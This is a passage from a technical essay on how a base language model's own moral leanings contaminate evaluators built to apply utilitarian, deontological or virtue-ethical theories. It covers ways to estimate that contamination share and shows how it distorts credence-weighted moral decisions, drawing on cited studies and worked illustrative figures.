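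A possible halo also appears in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). People and language models read dilemmas with two options and proposed a third that changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone left out of the dilemma. Three graduate-level philosophy specialists designed a checklist for each of three moral theories and scored 80 instances, with two of them rating each proposal under each theory.

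| Who wrote the proposals | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 88.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

GPT-5 came first under all three theories and people came last. The prompt contained no instruction to follow any of these theories, yet GPT-5 scored 92.6 on the deontological checklist. If a designer had labelled GPT-5 a deontological evaluator and tested it only with that checklist, the score would have looked like strong evidence of faithfulness.

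The result does not establish a halo effect, however, because the proposals were supposed to ease the conflict, and one that succeeds may really be better by the standards of all three theories. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the models were limited to 25 words and people were asked for 20 to 30. The specialists also distinguished between checklist items, scoring GPT-5 about 20 points above the human writers on duty and on practical wisdom, but less than 3 points above them on whether the agent would act willingly.

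A designer can test for a halo effect by including answers that should score well under one theory and badly under another. A well-written argument for killing one innocent person to save five, for example, should do well on a utilitarian rubric and badly on a Kantian one. If it does well on both, the scoring is probably rewarding good writing.

Language-model judges may add a bias towards answers written by language models. In another part of their study, Choi and colleagues had people and 15 language models choose between a dilemma's two original options and two new ones. People chose a new option about 60 per cent of the time when a person had written it and 62 per cent when GPT-5 had. The language models averaged 41 per cent for human-written options and 82 per cent for GPT-5's. The two kinds of option belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause. Still, the gap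 is large enough that a designer should also have people grade a sample of the answers.

### Consistency and faithfulness

A moral theory's verdict on a case stays the same as long as the facts and the version of the theory do. An evaluator that calls an act permissible on one run and impermissible on the next has therefore misrepresented the theory at least once, unless the theory leaves the case open.

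A consistent evaluator can still misrepresent its theory. Suppose a case states that a lie would comfort a dying woman and affect nobody else, and a utilitarian evaluator judges the lie wrong in each of ten runs. Its verdicts are consistent, but they are mistaken by utilitarian standards. A strong base disposition against lying would produce this pattern.

The arithmetic shows why agreement between runs can't identify the better evaluator. Suppose a case has two possible verdicts and an evaluator gives the correct one with probability p on each independent run. The probability that two runs agree is:

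p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and it is also 0.68 for p = 0.2, so an evaluator that is usually right and one that is usually wrong would look equally consistent. A contaminated evaluator may even be more consistent than an accurate one, because repeating a familiar moral reaction can be easier than working out what an unfamiliar theory implies.

A majority vote over several runs has the same limitation. It will be right more often than a single run if p is 0.8, but wrong more often if the base disposition makes p 0.2. A designer should therefore compare the individual runs with the answer key before combining them.

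### A search for contradictions

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum studied consistency within a school of thought in *Incoherent by Design?* They wrote three prompts for each of four scenarios under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The wording of the prompts suggested the school without naming it, and each prompt ended with the question "Is this morally correct?" Three small open-weight models answered them: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

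Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language for expressing what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. For each scenario and school, each of the three models had three answers. This made three pairs per model to check for contradictions, or nine in total.

| Scenario | Contradictory pairs, deontological prompts | Contradictory pairs, utilitarian prompts |
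|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Dividing funds between busy and small libraries | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Funding care for dying children or a screening clinic | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| All scenarios | 9 of 36 (25%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

The paper's headline figure of contradictions in up to 78 per cent of pairs comes from the first scenario under deontology. The deontological prompts produced no contradictions in two of the other three scenarios. The paper gives the utilitarian average as 22 per cent, but the entries in its table average 19 per cent.

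Some of these contradictions depend on how the study translated the answers into formulas. In one of Llama's answers about the mother with dementia, the right choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it depends on long-term effects and on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. Both answers are sympathetic to the lie, and a person could accept both without contradiction. But Nokhiz and colleagues treat them as inconsistent because one formula describes a fact and the other an obligation, so the two "do not completely align".

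The prompts also varied more than they should in a test of consistency. In one prompt about the mother, the question was whether it was right to lie in violation of a universal duty, and in another it was whether it was right to tell the truth in violation of a duty to protect her. These questions are about opposite acts and suggest different versions of deontology, the first closer to Kant's and the second to Ross's.

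The utilitarian library prompts differed in their facts. In one, funding small rural branches would bring a large gain that outweighed city users' convenience. In another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use across the city. A faithful utilitarian could easily give different verdicts in these two cases, so a changed verdict would not be evidence of unfaithfulness. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that the different benefits implied by the prompts may explain some of the inconsistencies.

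Llama's reasons are more revealing here than the number of contradictions. Both answers favoured equal access to libraries, and the first appealed to social justice and equality without comparing total benefits. This could indicate a base disposition towards fairness, though the prompts did not include an instruction to judge as a utilitarian.

The study used small models, which limits what it shows about larger ones. But size does not explain the differences among these three. Mistral, the smallest, had 3 contradictory pairs out of 24 under the two schools in the table, compared with 5 for GPT-OSS-20B and 8 for Llama.

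A designer can avoid most of these problems by assigning the evaluator a stated version of the theory, asking about the same act each time, and keeping every fact that the theory treats as relevant. Only opposite verdicts on that act should count as contradictions. Running each wording several times also helps. If verdicts vary as much between runs of the same wording as between wordings, the differences between wordings are probably random. If verdicts stay the same across runs of each wording but change between wordings, the evaluator is responding to the phrasing.

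## Measuring how much of a verdict comes from the shared base model

An evaluator's errors may come from the base model's moral leanings or from something else, such as a misread question. A designer can investigate this by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with those the same model gives when the prompt names no theory, and by rebuilding the evaluator on a different base model. A study of general-purpose reward models provides the best evidence that a base model has a lasting influence on models built from it.

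### What reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-weight reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test. Developers had built six from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models.

The method is to ask a reward model a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This way, researchers don't have to guess which answers will score well. In earlier work with this method, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much reward models' token rankings differed. When one developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love",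 and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that sorts words into agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). Scoring the whole vocabulary for many prompts takes a lot of computation, so for this comparison they scored only words from the dictionary, as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

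The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did as answers to "the best thing", while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", so the models were not just giving certain words high scores whatever the question. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, and it leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups.

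Llama-based models favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models, and their top answers still include more communion words than agency words. In a search of all tokens shared by both vocabularies, the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

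A second dictionary covers five kinds of moral concern. When the prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so the evidence on the other four is weaker.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

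If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they came from should have them too. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 nouns as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions differed from each other in the same way as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions, which had not yet been instruction-tuned.

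They also compared the two language models directly, using a result from the theory of training on human feedback. Let π₁(y|x) be the probability that model 1 answers prompt x with y. Training model 1 on a reward r, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, ideally produces a model 2 with these probabilities:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward that would turn one model into the other:

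r(x, y) = (1/β) · ln(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so the ratio of two models' probabilities ranks answers just as a reward model would. But the ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would write. To avoid this, Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure picked out those words.

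"Freedom" was the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" question under the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" was the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so a designer can't count on a larger base model being more neutral.

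### How much training removes it

Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. During training on about 77,000 preference pairs, they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary again.

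The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Further runs used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data had little effect, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma.

This figure does not apply to other base models. A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two had not closed after about 100,000 pairs. Another team's published reward models, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues say that establishing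 this would require more targeted experiments.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. The models chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model put on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker comes across. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two feedback datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted the weights but generally did not make them similar across the two base models, and Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative. The exception was that, under one training method, all four combinations ended with a similar balance between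 the speaker's wish to seem informative and wish to seem kind.

### From value words to moral theories

Neither study tested a moral theory. Ranking "freedom" above "love" does not judge an act, and utilitarians and Kantians could agree on the ranking, while members of either group could disagree with one another about it. The training data recorded which chatbot answers people or language models preferred, not what a theory implies. The experiments show that some leanings of base models survive when the models are trained on identical data, but they do not show that moral leanings survive in an evaluator trained on a theory's verdicts.

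The inference is reasonable, because a designer would build a theory-specific reward model from the same kind of base model with the same loss. But 100,000 pairs is a poor guide to how much theory-labelled data is enough. ETHICS has only about 23,000 utilitarian pairs, which suggests that the base model's influence could be large. Fewer pairs may be enough, though, because every conflict case directly counters a contrary leaning, while most comparisons between chatbot answers have no bearing on freedom or love. An and Du changed their model's verdicts a great deal with fewer than 700 scenarios. Since this evidence is mixed, the designer has to measure the influence in the evaluator itself.

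### The no-theory baseline

The designer gets a no-theory baseline for a prompted persona by deleting everything about the theory from the prompt and changing nothing else. AMULED's unassigned "moral agent" condition apparently fell short of this because it kept the long description of the moral clusters.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues provide a precedent in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024). They put statements typical of a personality trait or an outlook into the prompts of six models, then asked yes-or-no questions about further statements. They also asked the questions without any steering statements and measured how far each model moved from that baseline. The baselines varied widely. For some traits, a model was already so close to one end of the scale that it could barely move further in that direction. These are small, older models, so the results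 are weak evidence of how steerable current ones are, but the design is still sound.

In one of their examples, the baseline failed because the model didn't answer the question. When they asked Llama 3 8B, without assigning a persona, whether it often starts arguments, it replied that it was an AI assistant with no personal interactions, which left nothing to compare with the persona's answer. For moral cases, the designer can reduce this problem by offering a fixed set of verdicts in varying order.

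A second useful baseline replaces the theory with a general instruction of similar length, such as to think carefully about the ethics of the case. If this instruction changes the verdicts as much as the theory does, the theory's content may have contributed little to the change. This is a realistic worry because Xu and Sun's steering vectors mostly carried a general request to apply some ethical framework.

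A classifier needs a different procedure, because its output layer gives no meaningful verdicts before training. The designer can give the cases to the underlying language model and compare the probabilities it assigns to "permissible" and "impermissible". The work on agency and communion words supports this approach, since the language models' probabilities differed in the same direction as the reward models' scores.

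### Estimating the contamination share

With a baseline and an answer key, a designer can estimate the contamination share, λ. The simplest model treats each verdict as a draw from two sources. With probability 1 − λ the evaluator gives its theory's verdict, and with probability λ it gives the base model's. If m is the proportion of cases on which the evaluator matches its own key, and b is the proportion on which the baseline matches that key, then:

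m = (1 − λ) + λb

λ = (1 − m) / (1 − b)

The denominator is the proportion of cases where the base model disagrees with the theory, because contamination can cause an error only in those cases.

In the earlier cross-scoring table, the utilitarian evaluator gave the utilitarian verdict in 60 of the 100 cases and the deontological evaluator gave it in 10. Suppose the no-theory baseline gives it in 20.

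| Illustrative figures | Utilitarian evaluator | Deontological evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the evaluator matches its own key | 60 | 90 |
| Cases where the baseline matches that key | 20 | 80 |
| Evaluator's errors | 40 | 10 |
| Cases where the baseline disagrees with the key | 80 | 20 |
| Contamination share, λ | 40 / 80 = 0.5 | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |

The deontological evaluator looks 90 per cent faithful and the utilitarian one only 60 per cent, but both have the same contamination share, since each follows the base model half of the time. The deontological evaluator scores higher because the base model's own verdicts are usually deontological.

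The size of the shift from the baseline would also be misleading. The assigned theory moved the utilitarian evaluator by 40 cases and the deontological one by 10, but it could have moved them by at most 80 and 20. Miehling and colleagues divide the shift by the full length of the scale, which would give roughly 0.4 and 0.1 here. That is a fair measure of how much a prompt changes behaviour, but to estimate λ, the designer has to divide by the largest possible shift for each evaluator.

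The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline gave the utilitarian verdict 10 times instead of 20, λ would be 1 for the deontological evaluator and about 0.44 for the utilitarian one. If it gave that verdict only 5 times, the instruction to judge as a deontologist would have moved the verdicts away from deontology, and the formula would give a λ of 2 for the deontological evaluator. A share can't exceed 1, so the simple model wouldn't fit.

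The two estimates of 0.5 also differ in precision. The utilitarian estimate comes from 40 errors in 80 cases, with an exact 95 per cent interval of about 0.39 to 0.61. The deontological estimate comes from only 10 errors in 20 cases, so its interval is wider, at about 0.27 to 0.73. Adding cases on which the base model already agrees with deontology would raise the evaluator's apparent accuracy without narrowing this interval. The designer should instead run the baseline on a large pool of draft cases and select a test set with many cases on which the baseline disagrees with each theory.

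For evaluators that return numbers, the equivalent model is a weighted average. If W is the score that the theory implies, B is the base model's score and S is the evaluator's score, then:

S = (1 − λ)W + λB

Suppose utilitarianism scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while the base model scores them at −4 and −1. An evaluator that returns −2.5 and −3 has a λ of 0.5 on both options. With many cases, the designer can fit one λ to all the scores by least squares. The same equation is the starting point for removing the base model's component from a score. All the scores have to be on one scale, because otherwise a reward model that only halves every number could appear more contaminated when it isn't.

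### Telling contamination from noise

An evaluator that makes 40 errors in 100 cases might simply be unreliable, rather than influenced by the base disposition. The distribution of the errors can distinguish these explanations. Contamination causes errors only where the base model disagrees with the theory, but noise that is equally common everywhere also causes errors where they agree.

| Utilitarian evaluator with 60 correct verdicts (illustrative figures) | Correct where the base model agrees with the theory (20 cases) | Correct where it disagrees (80 cases) |
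|---|---|---|
| Contamination only, λ = 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Even noise only | 12 | 48 |
| Contamination and some noise | 18 | 42 |

An evaluator that was right 60 per cent of the time on every kind of case would get all 20 cases in the first group right only about once in 27,000 tests. The same check works for the deontological evaluator, with the two groups swapped. If its errors come from contamination by the base model, it should get all 80 cases right where the base model agrees with deontology and 10 of the 20 where it doesn't. If its errors are random and equally likely in both groups, it should get 72 and 18 right.

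Real evaluators probably have both faults, as in the last row of the table. Suppose that noise reverses any verdict with the same probability. If a is the accuracy where the base model agrees with the theory and d is the accuracy where it disagrees, then:

λ = (a − d) / (2a − 1)

For the last row, a is 0.9 and d is 0.525, so λ is about 0.47 and the noise rate is 10 per cent. The simple formula gives a λ of 0.5 because it attributes every error to the base model. The noise rate is uncertain because the first group has only 20 cases, and 18 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

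Repeated runs of the evaluator don't replace a comparison with the base model, because a misreading can recur on every run and look as stable as a moral leaning. But the designer should run the base model repeatedly too. If it calls an act permissible in six runs out of ten, the designer should record its verdict as 0.6 rather than round it up to 1.

### What the estimate assumes

The mixture model describes a pattern in the verdicts, not a mechanism inside the network, and it can go wrong in several ways.

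The estimate of λ assumes that the answer key is correct. It may be too low if a language model helped write the key.

It also uses one λ for every case. A base model might have a strong disposition about killing and a weak one about promises. Suppose half of the 80 cases on which the baseline disagrees with utilitarianism are about killing, and these produce 36 of the 40 errors. Then λ is 0.9 for killing and 0.1 for the rest, and the overall figure of 0.5 is far from both. Where there are enough cases, the designer should calculate λ separately for each kind of case that matters in use.

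Another assumption is that the baseline measures the same disposition that influences verdicts after a theory is assigned. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The study gave four language models 131 everyday disputes on which human annotators had split evenly over whether the narrator or the other party was in the wrong. The models rated blame from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others), with and without personas. The 500 personas combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality.

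For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the average rating was below 3 for every group of personas, so these models tended to blame the narrator whatever persona they had. Politics and personality made the largest difference, but only to how much the models blamed the narrator. Without a persona, the three models averaged 2.86, 2.63 and 2.61. Qwen3-235B was the exception. It averaged 3.15 and tended more to blame the others.

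A tendency that persists across every persona is consistent with contamination, but GPT-4o's ratings don't fit the mixture model well. That model requires a persona's average to lie between the baseline and the persona's own view. GPT-4o's baseline of 2.86 was higher than its average for any group of personas. For the mixture model to hold, left-wing and right-wing, agreeable and disagreeable personas would all have to blame the narrator more than GPT-4o does by default. It seems more likely that assigning a persona changed the ratings, whatever the persona was.

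If an assigned theory has a similar general effect, the bare baseline will misstate the base disposition. The second baseline, with its general instruction about ethics, gives some idea of how large the error is. If it produced the utilitarian verdict 30 times instead of 20, λ would rise from 0.5 to about 0.57 for the utilitarian evaluator and fall from 0.5 to about 0.33 for the deontological one. The designer should then report both values for each evaluator.

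The blame may also have other sources. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, Llama's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, so its apparent leaning may partly reflect a tendency to favour whichever option came first. GPT-4o's average barely changed, from 2.72 to 2.59. GPT-4o had also rewritten every dispute as a short first-person story, which could have made the narrators seem more or less blameworthy than they did to the human annotators. The study also can't show how many ratings were wrong for the persona, because there is no known correct rating for, say, a middle-class Brazilian of 40.

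The most serious difficulty is that the cases on which a base model disagrees with a theory may be harder than the others. Many of these cases are strange, and some require the evaluator to compare several outcomes. An evaluator with no moral leaning could make most of its errors on them and so appear contaminated by the base model. Using separate questions to check whether the evaluator has the facts right removes some of this doubt, and using a second base model can remove more.

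### Swapping the base model

To swap bases, the designer rebuilds the evaluator from another base model. For a prompted persona, this means sending the same prompt to the second model. For a classifier or reward model, it means training the second model with the same data and settings, as Christian and colleagues did. The new evaluator needs its own no-theory baseline.

Suppose that the second base model gives the utilitarian verdict in 50 of the 100 cases, including all 20 in which the first one does. If λ is again 0.5, the new utilitarian evaluator will match its key 75 times, compared with 60 for the original. It scores higher because its base model agrees with utilitarianism more often, although it follows its theory no more closely.

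The 30 cases on which the two base models differ are the most informative. In these cases, the first model gives the deontological verdict and the second gives the utilitarian one. The table shows how many of the 30 each utilitarian evaluator would get right under two explanations.

| Explanation (illustrative figures) | Evaluator from the first base | Evaluator from the second base |
|---|---|---|
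| Contamination, λ = 0.5 for both | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The cases are hard for any model | 15 of 30 | about 15 of 30 |

If changing the base model shifts the errors in the direction that the baselines predict, difficulty is a poor explanation for them. So is an error in the answer key, because both evaluators are scored against the same key. However, the second model may simply be more capable, so the designer should also look for cases where the second base model disagrees with the theory and the first agrees. If the second evaluator is contaminated by its base model, it should do worse than the original on those cases, even if it is more capable.

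The designer can also compare the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one model to see which stage of training produced a leaning. If the leaning appears only after instruction tuning, an evaluator built from the pretrained version might avoid it.

### Leanings that all the base models share

Swapping base models detects only differences between them. If every available model has the same leaning, evaluators built from different models will make the same errors, and their agreement may look like evidence that they are right.

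Such leanings seem to exist. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models from six families a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure five moral concerns. The models answered each question with a rating from 0 to 5, both without a persona and as each of 100 personas. The table gives averages across the models, including those for three personas that the researchers chose because they caused large shifts.

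| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Persona 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Persona 86 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

Without a persona, all 15 models rated fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. A designer who built an evaluator for a theory that emphasises loyalty or authority could move it from a Claude model to a Llama or Gemini model and find the same leaning each time. A similar problem could arise with the models Liu and colleagues tested, because the three that tended to blame the narrator came from three different developers. A designer who compared only those three would have seen nothing unusual, but including Qwen3 would have revealed the tendency.

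A leaning that models share isn't necessarily fixed. Persona 25 raised the average for authority from 2.55 to 4.58, so the models could move far from their defaults. But these personas had no answer key either, so the result doesn't show whether the models moved as far as the persona required, or in the right direction.

Costa and colleagues also measured how much each model's answers varied between personas and how stable they were when the model answered repeatedly as one persona. The most changeable model varied only about 1.6 times as much between personas as the least changeable. Stability differed between models by a factor of about 33, and model family accounted for almost all of this difference. The two measures were essentially uncorrelated, which is another reason to estimate noise separately from the response to an assigned theory.

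They infer that the response to personas comes mainly from pretraining, because models from different developers learn from similar text. They did not test this by comparing the same models before and after later training. Developers also use similar methods in later training, which could also make their models respond alike.

The estimate of λ compares an evaluator with an answer key of what its theory implies, not with other models, so it still works when every base model leans the same way. The designer should look for cases where all the baselines give the same verdict but the theory implies a different one, and should report the evaluators' accuracy on these cases separately.

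The same limit applies to the experiments on agency and communion words. They measured the distance between reward models built from different bases, with no independent standard for how high "freedom" or "love" ought to rank. After training on about 100,000 preference pairs, the Llama and Gemma models were close to each other, but both could still have kept any leanings their bases shared.

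## What contamination does to the credences

Once the designer has estimated each evaluator's contamination share, λ, they can use simple algebra to calculate how much weight each theory actually has in the module's decisions and how much has shifted to the base model.

### Effective weights

In the mixture model used to estimate λ, evaluator i combines its theory's score, Wᵢ, with the base model's score, B:

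Sᵢ(a) = (1 − λᵢ)Wᵢ(a) + λᵢB(a)

Putting these scores into the credence-weighted sum and collecting the terms that contain B gives:

V(a) = Σ Cᵢ(1 − λᵢ)Wᵢ(a) + (Σ Cᵢλᵢ)B(a)

Theory i therefore has an effective weight of Cᵢ(1 − λᵢ), and the base model has Σ Cᵢλᵢ. The weights of all the theories and the base model add up to 1, as the credences did.

| Illustrative figures | Stated credence | Contamination share, λ | Effective weight |
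|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Deontology | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Base model | none | – | 0.27 |

Although the designer gave the base model no weight, it has as much here as deontology. Most of that weight comes from utilitarianism, whose clear lead over deontology has almost disappeared. If λ had been the same for all three evaluators, the theories would have kept their ratio of 5 to 3 to 2, but the base model would still have had a share of λ.

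These weights apply to scores on a common scale. A small weight can still decide the outcome if the scores it multiplies are very large.

### When the decision changes

Consider a choice between two options. For each theory, take the score of the first option minus the score of the second, so that a positive number favours the first. Suppose the differences are +1 for utilitarianism, −1 for deontology, −0.2 for virtue ethics and −1 for the base model. With faithful evaluators, the module would choose the first option:

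0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = +0.16

With the effective weights in the table, it chooses the second:

0.30 × 1 + 0.27 × (−1) + 0.16 × (−0.2) + 0.27 × (−1) = −0.272

Much less contamination would have been enough to overturn the decision. If every evaluator has the same λ, the total is 0.16(1 − λ) − λ, which turns negative once λ exceeds 0.16/1.16, or about 0.14. This threshold is low because the decision was close. With a faithful total of +0.8, λ would have had to exceed 0.44.

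If the base model had favoured the first option by 1, the total would have been +0.268 and the decision would have stood. If every evaluator has the same λ, contamination changes a decision only when the base model disagrees with the credence-weighted view of the theories. Unequal values of λ can change a decision even when the base model is indifferent. With the effective weights in the table and an indifferent base model, the total would be −0.002, because utilitarianism has lost more of its weight than the theories that oppose it. A designer who watched only the decisions might not notice the contamination for a long time, because the theories and the base model agree about most everyday cases.

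The module can also choose an option that every theory rejects. Suppose each theory favors the first of two options by 1 and the base model favors the second by 4. The module then chooses the second option once the base model's effective weight exceeds 0.2. A rule for combining theories satisfies the Pareto principle if it never overrides a unanimous preference in this way. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that one of their voting methods satisfies it, but the proof is about the scores that go into the vote, so it doesn't extend to the theories themselves if the scores misrepresent them.

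Raising a theory's credence does not always restore its influence. Suppose utilitarianism favours an option by 1, and every other theory and the base model oppose it by 1. If C is the credence in utilitarianism and λ is its evaluator's contamination share, the total is:

2C(1 − λ) − 1

This is positive only if C is greater than 1/(2(1 − λ)). The credence must therefore exceed 0.5 for a faithful evaluator (λ = 0), 0.625 at a λ of 0.2, and 0.83 at a λ of 0.4. Once λ is above 0.5, the utilitarian option loses even at a credence of 1.

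### Varying the credences

This result suggests a test of the whole module. The designer takes a set of conflict cases, moves the credence in one theory from 0 to 1 in small steps, and records where the decision changes. If the answer key contains cardinal scores, it gives the point where the decision should change.

In Ecoffet and Lehman's basic trolley problem, X people are on the main track and one is on the side track. With faithful scores, the module diverts the trolley when the credence in utilitarianism exceeds 1/X. Suppose the base model prefers doing nothing by 3 points, however many people are in danger, and both evaluators have a λ of 0.5.

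| People on the main track (illustrative figures) | Credence needed to divert, faithful evaluators | Credence needed to divert, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | no credence is enough |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

At a credence of 0.6, the contaminated module would let five people die in one case and save ten in another. Someone who saw only those two decisions might take them for a reasonable compromise between the theories.

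Ecoffet and Lehman set a precedent by charting their agents' decisions against both the credences and the number of people on the track. They were comparing voting methods, and their charts show why the expected pattern must be derived from the same combination rule that the module uses. In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes, which it casts strategically. In a single trolley problem, each theory put its whole budget on its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were in danger. A faithful module using that rule would change its decision at a credence of 0.5 in every row of the table where the theories disagree.

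The test takes little compute for a module that only scores options, because the designer can store the evaluators' scores and redo the sums with new credences. It takes more if the designer uses the scores to train an agent, which may need new training for each set of credences. Ecoffet and Lehman propose giving the agent the credences as an input and training it in simulation across a wide range of them, so that the designer can change the credences later without retraining.

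Even without contamination, a decision may hardly respond to the credences, either because the theories agree about the case or because one theory's scores are large enough to outweigh the rest. In the firefighting robot example, the right room scores 9,000 higher than the left under deontology, and the left scores 1 higher than the right under utilitarianism. A perfectly faithful module therefore chooses the left room only if the credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.9999.

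Compromise options can also go unchosen because, as Newberry and Ord show, the credence-weighted sum tends to favour extremes. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 1, 10 and 5. The third option always totals 5, while the better of the other two always totals at least 5.5. The compromise would never be chosen, whatever the credences, even if the evaluators were faithful.

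A scaling error can also change the credence at which the decision switches. If the utilitarian evaluator ranked everything correctly but halved its scores, the credence needed to save five people would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. The test therefore shows that the credences are not working as intended, but the designer needs the comparison with the base model to find out why.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

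Ecoffet and Lehman divide each theory's scores by a standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, so that no theory gains influence just because its scores are larger. Takeshita and colleagues do the same, calculating the standard deviation across the options under consideration. This scaling corrects one effect of contamination but not another.

The difference shows up in the trolley problem with the large man, where the faithful utilitarian scores are −1 for pushing him, −2 for diverting the trolley and −5 for doing nothing. If the base model scores every option at −3, a λ of 0.5 gives −2, −2.5 and −4. The gaps are half as big as they should be, and dividing by the standard deviation restores them exactly. If the base model instead gives the options their deontological scores of −4, −1 and 0, a λ of 0.6 gives −2.8, −1.4 and −2. The table shows each evaluator's scores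 after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

| Utilitarian evaluator (illustrative figures) | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Contaminated by an indifferent base model | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Contaminated by a deontological base model | −1.28 | 1.16 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the evaluator ranks pushing the man as the worst option, while utilitarianism ranks it as the best. Before rescaling, the evaluator's scores were close together, so they had little influence on the total. Rescaling gives this wrong ranking as much influence as a correct one would have had.

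With only two options, dividing by the standard deviation across those options preserves only the direction of the preference. Every evaluator that isn't indifferent ends up with a gap of exactly 2. A utilitarian evaluator whose preference has shrunk from 4 points to 0.1 therefore has the same normalized gap as before, but a slightly higher λ would reverse its preference, with a gap of 2 in the opposite direction.

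Rescaling across a wider set of cases avoids this. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all situations the agent can encounter. Takeshita and colleagues also considered using a representative set of actions, but found it hard to say which actions are representative.

The standard deviation is also sensitive to extreme scores. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the trolley problem, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would choose it, but it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones. The utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley therefore had less weight, and in many cases the agent switched to doing nothing. With five people on the main track and scores rescaled within that single case, the doomsday option would raise the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert from 0.5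 to about 0.89. Contamination could have the same effect. If the base model treats one option as horrific and passes an extreme score to the utilitarian evaluator, that evaluator loses influence over the choice among the other options.

### Voting

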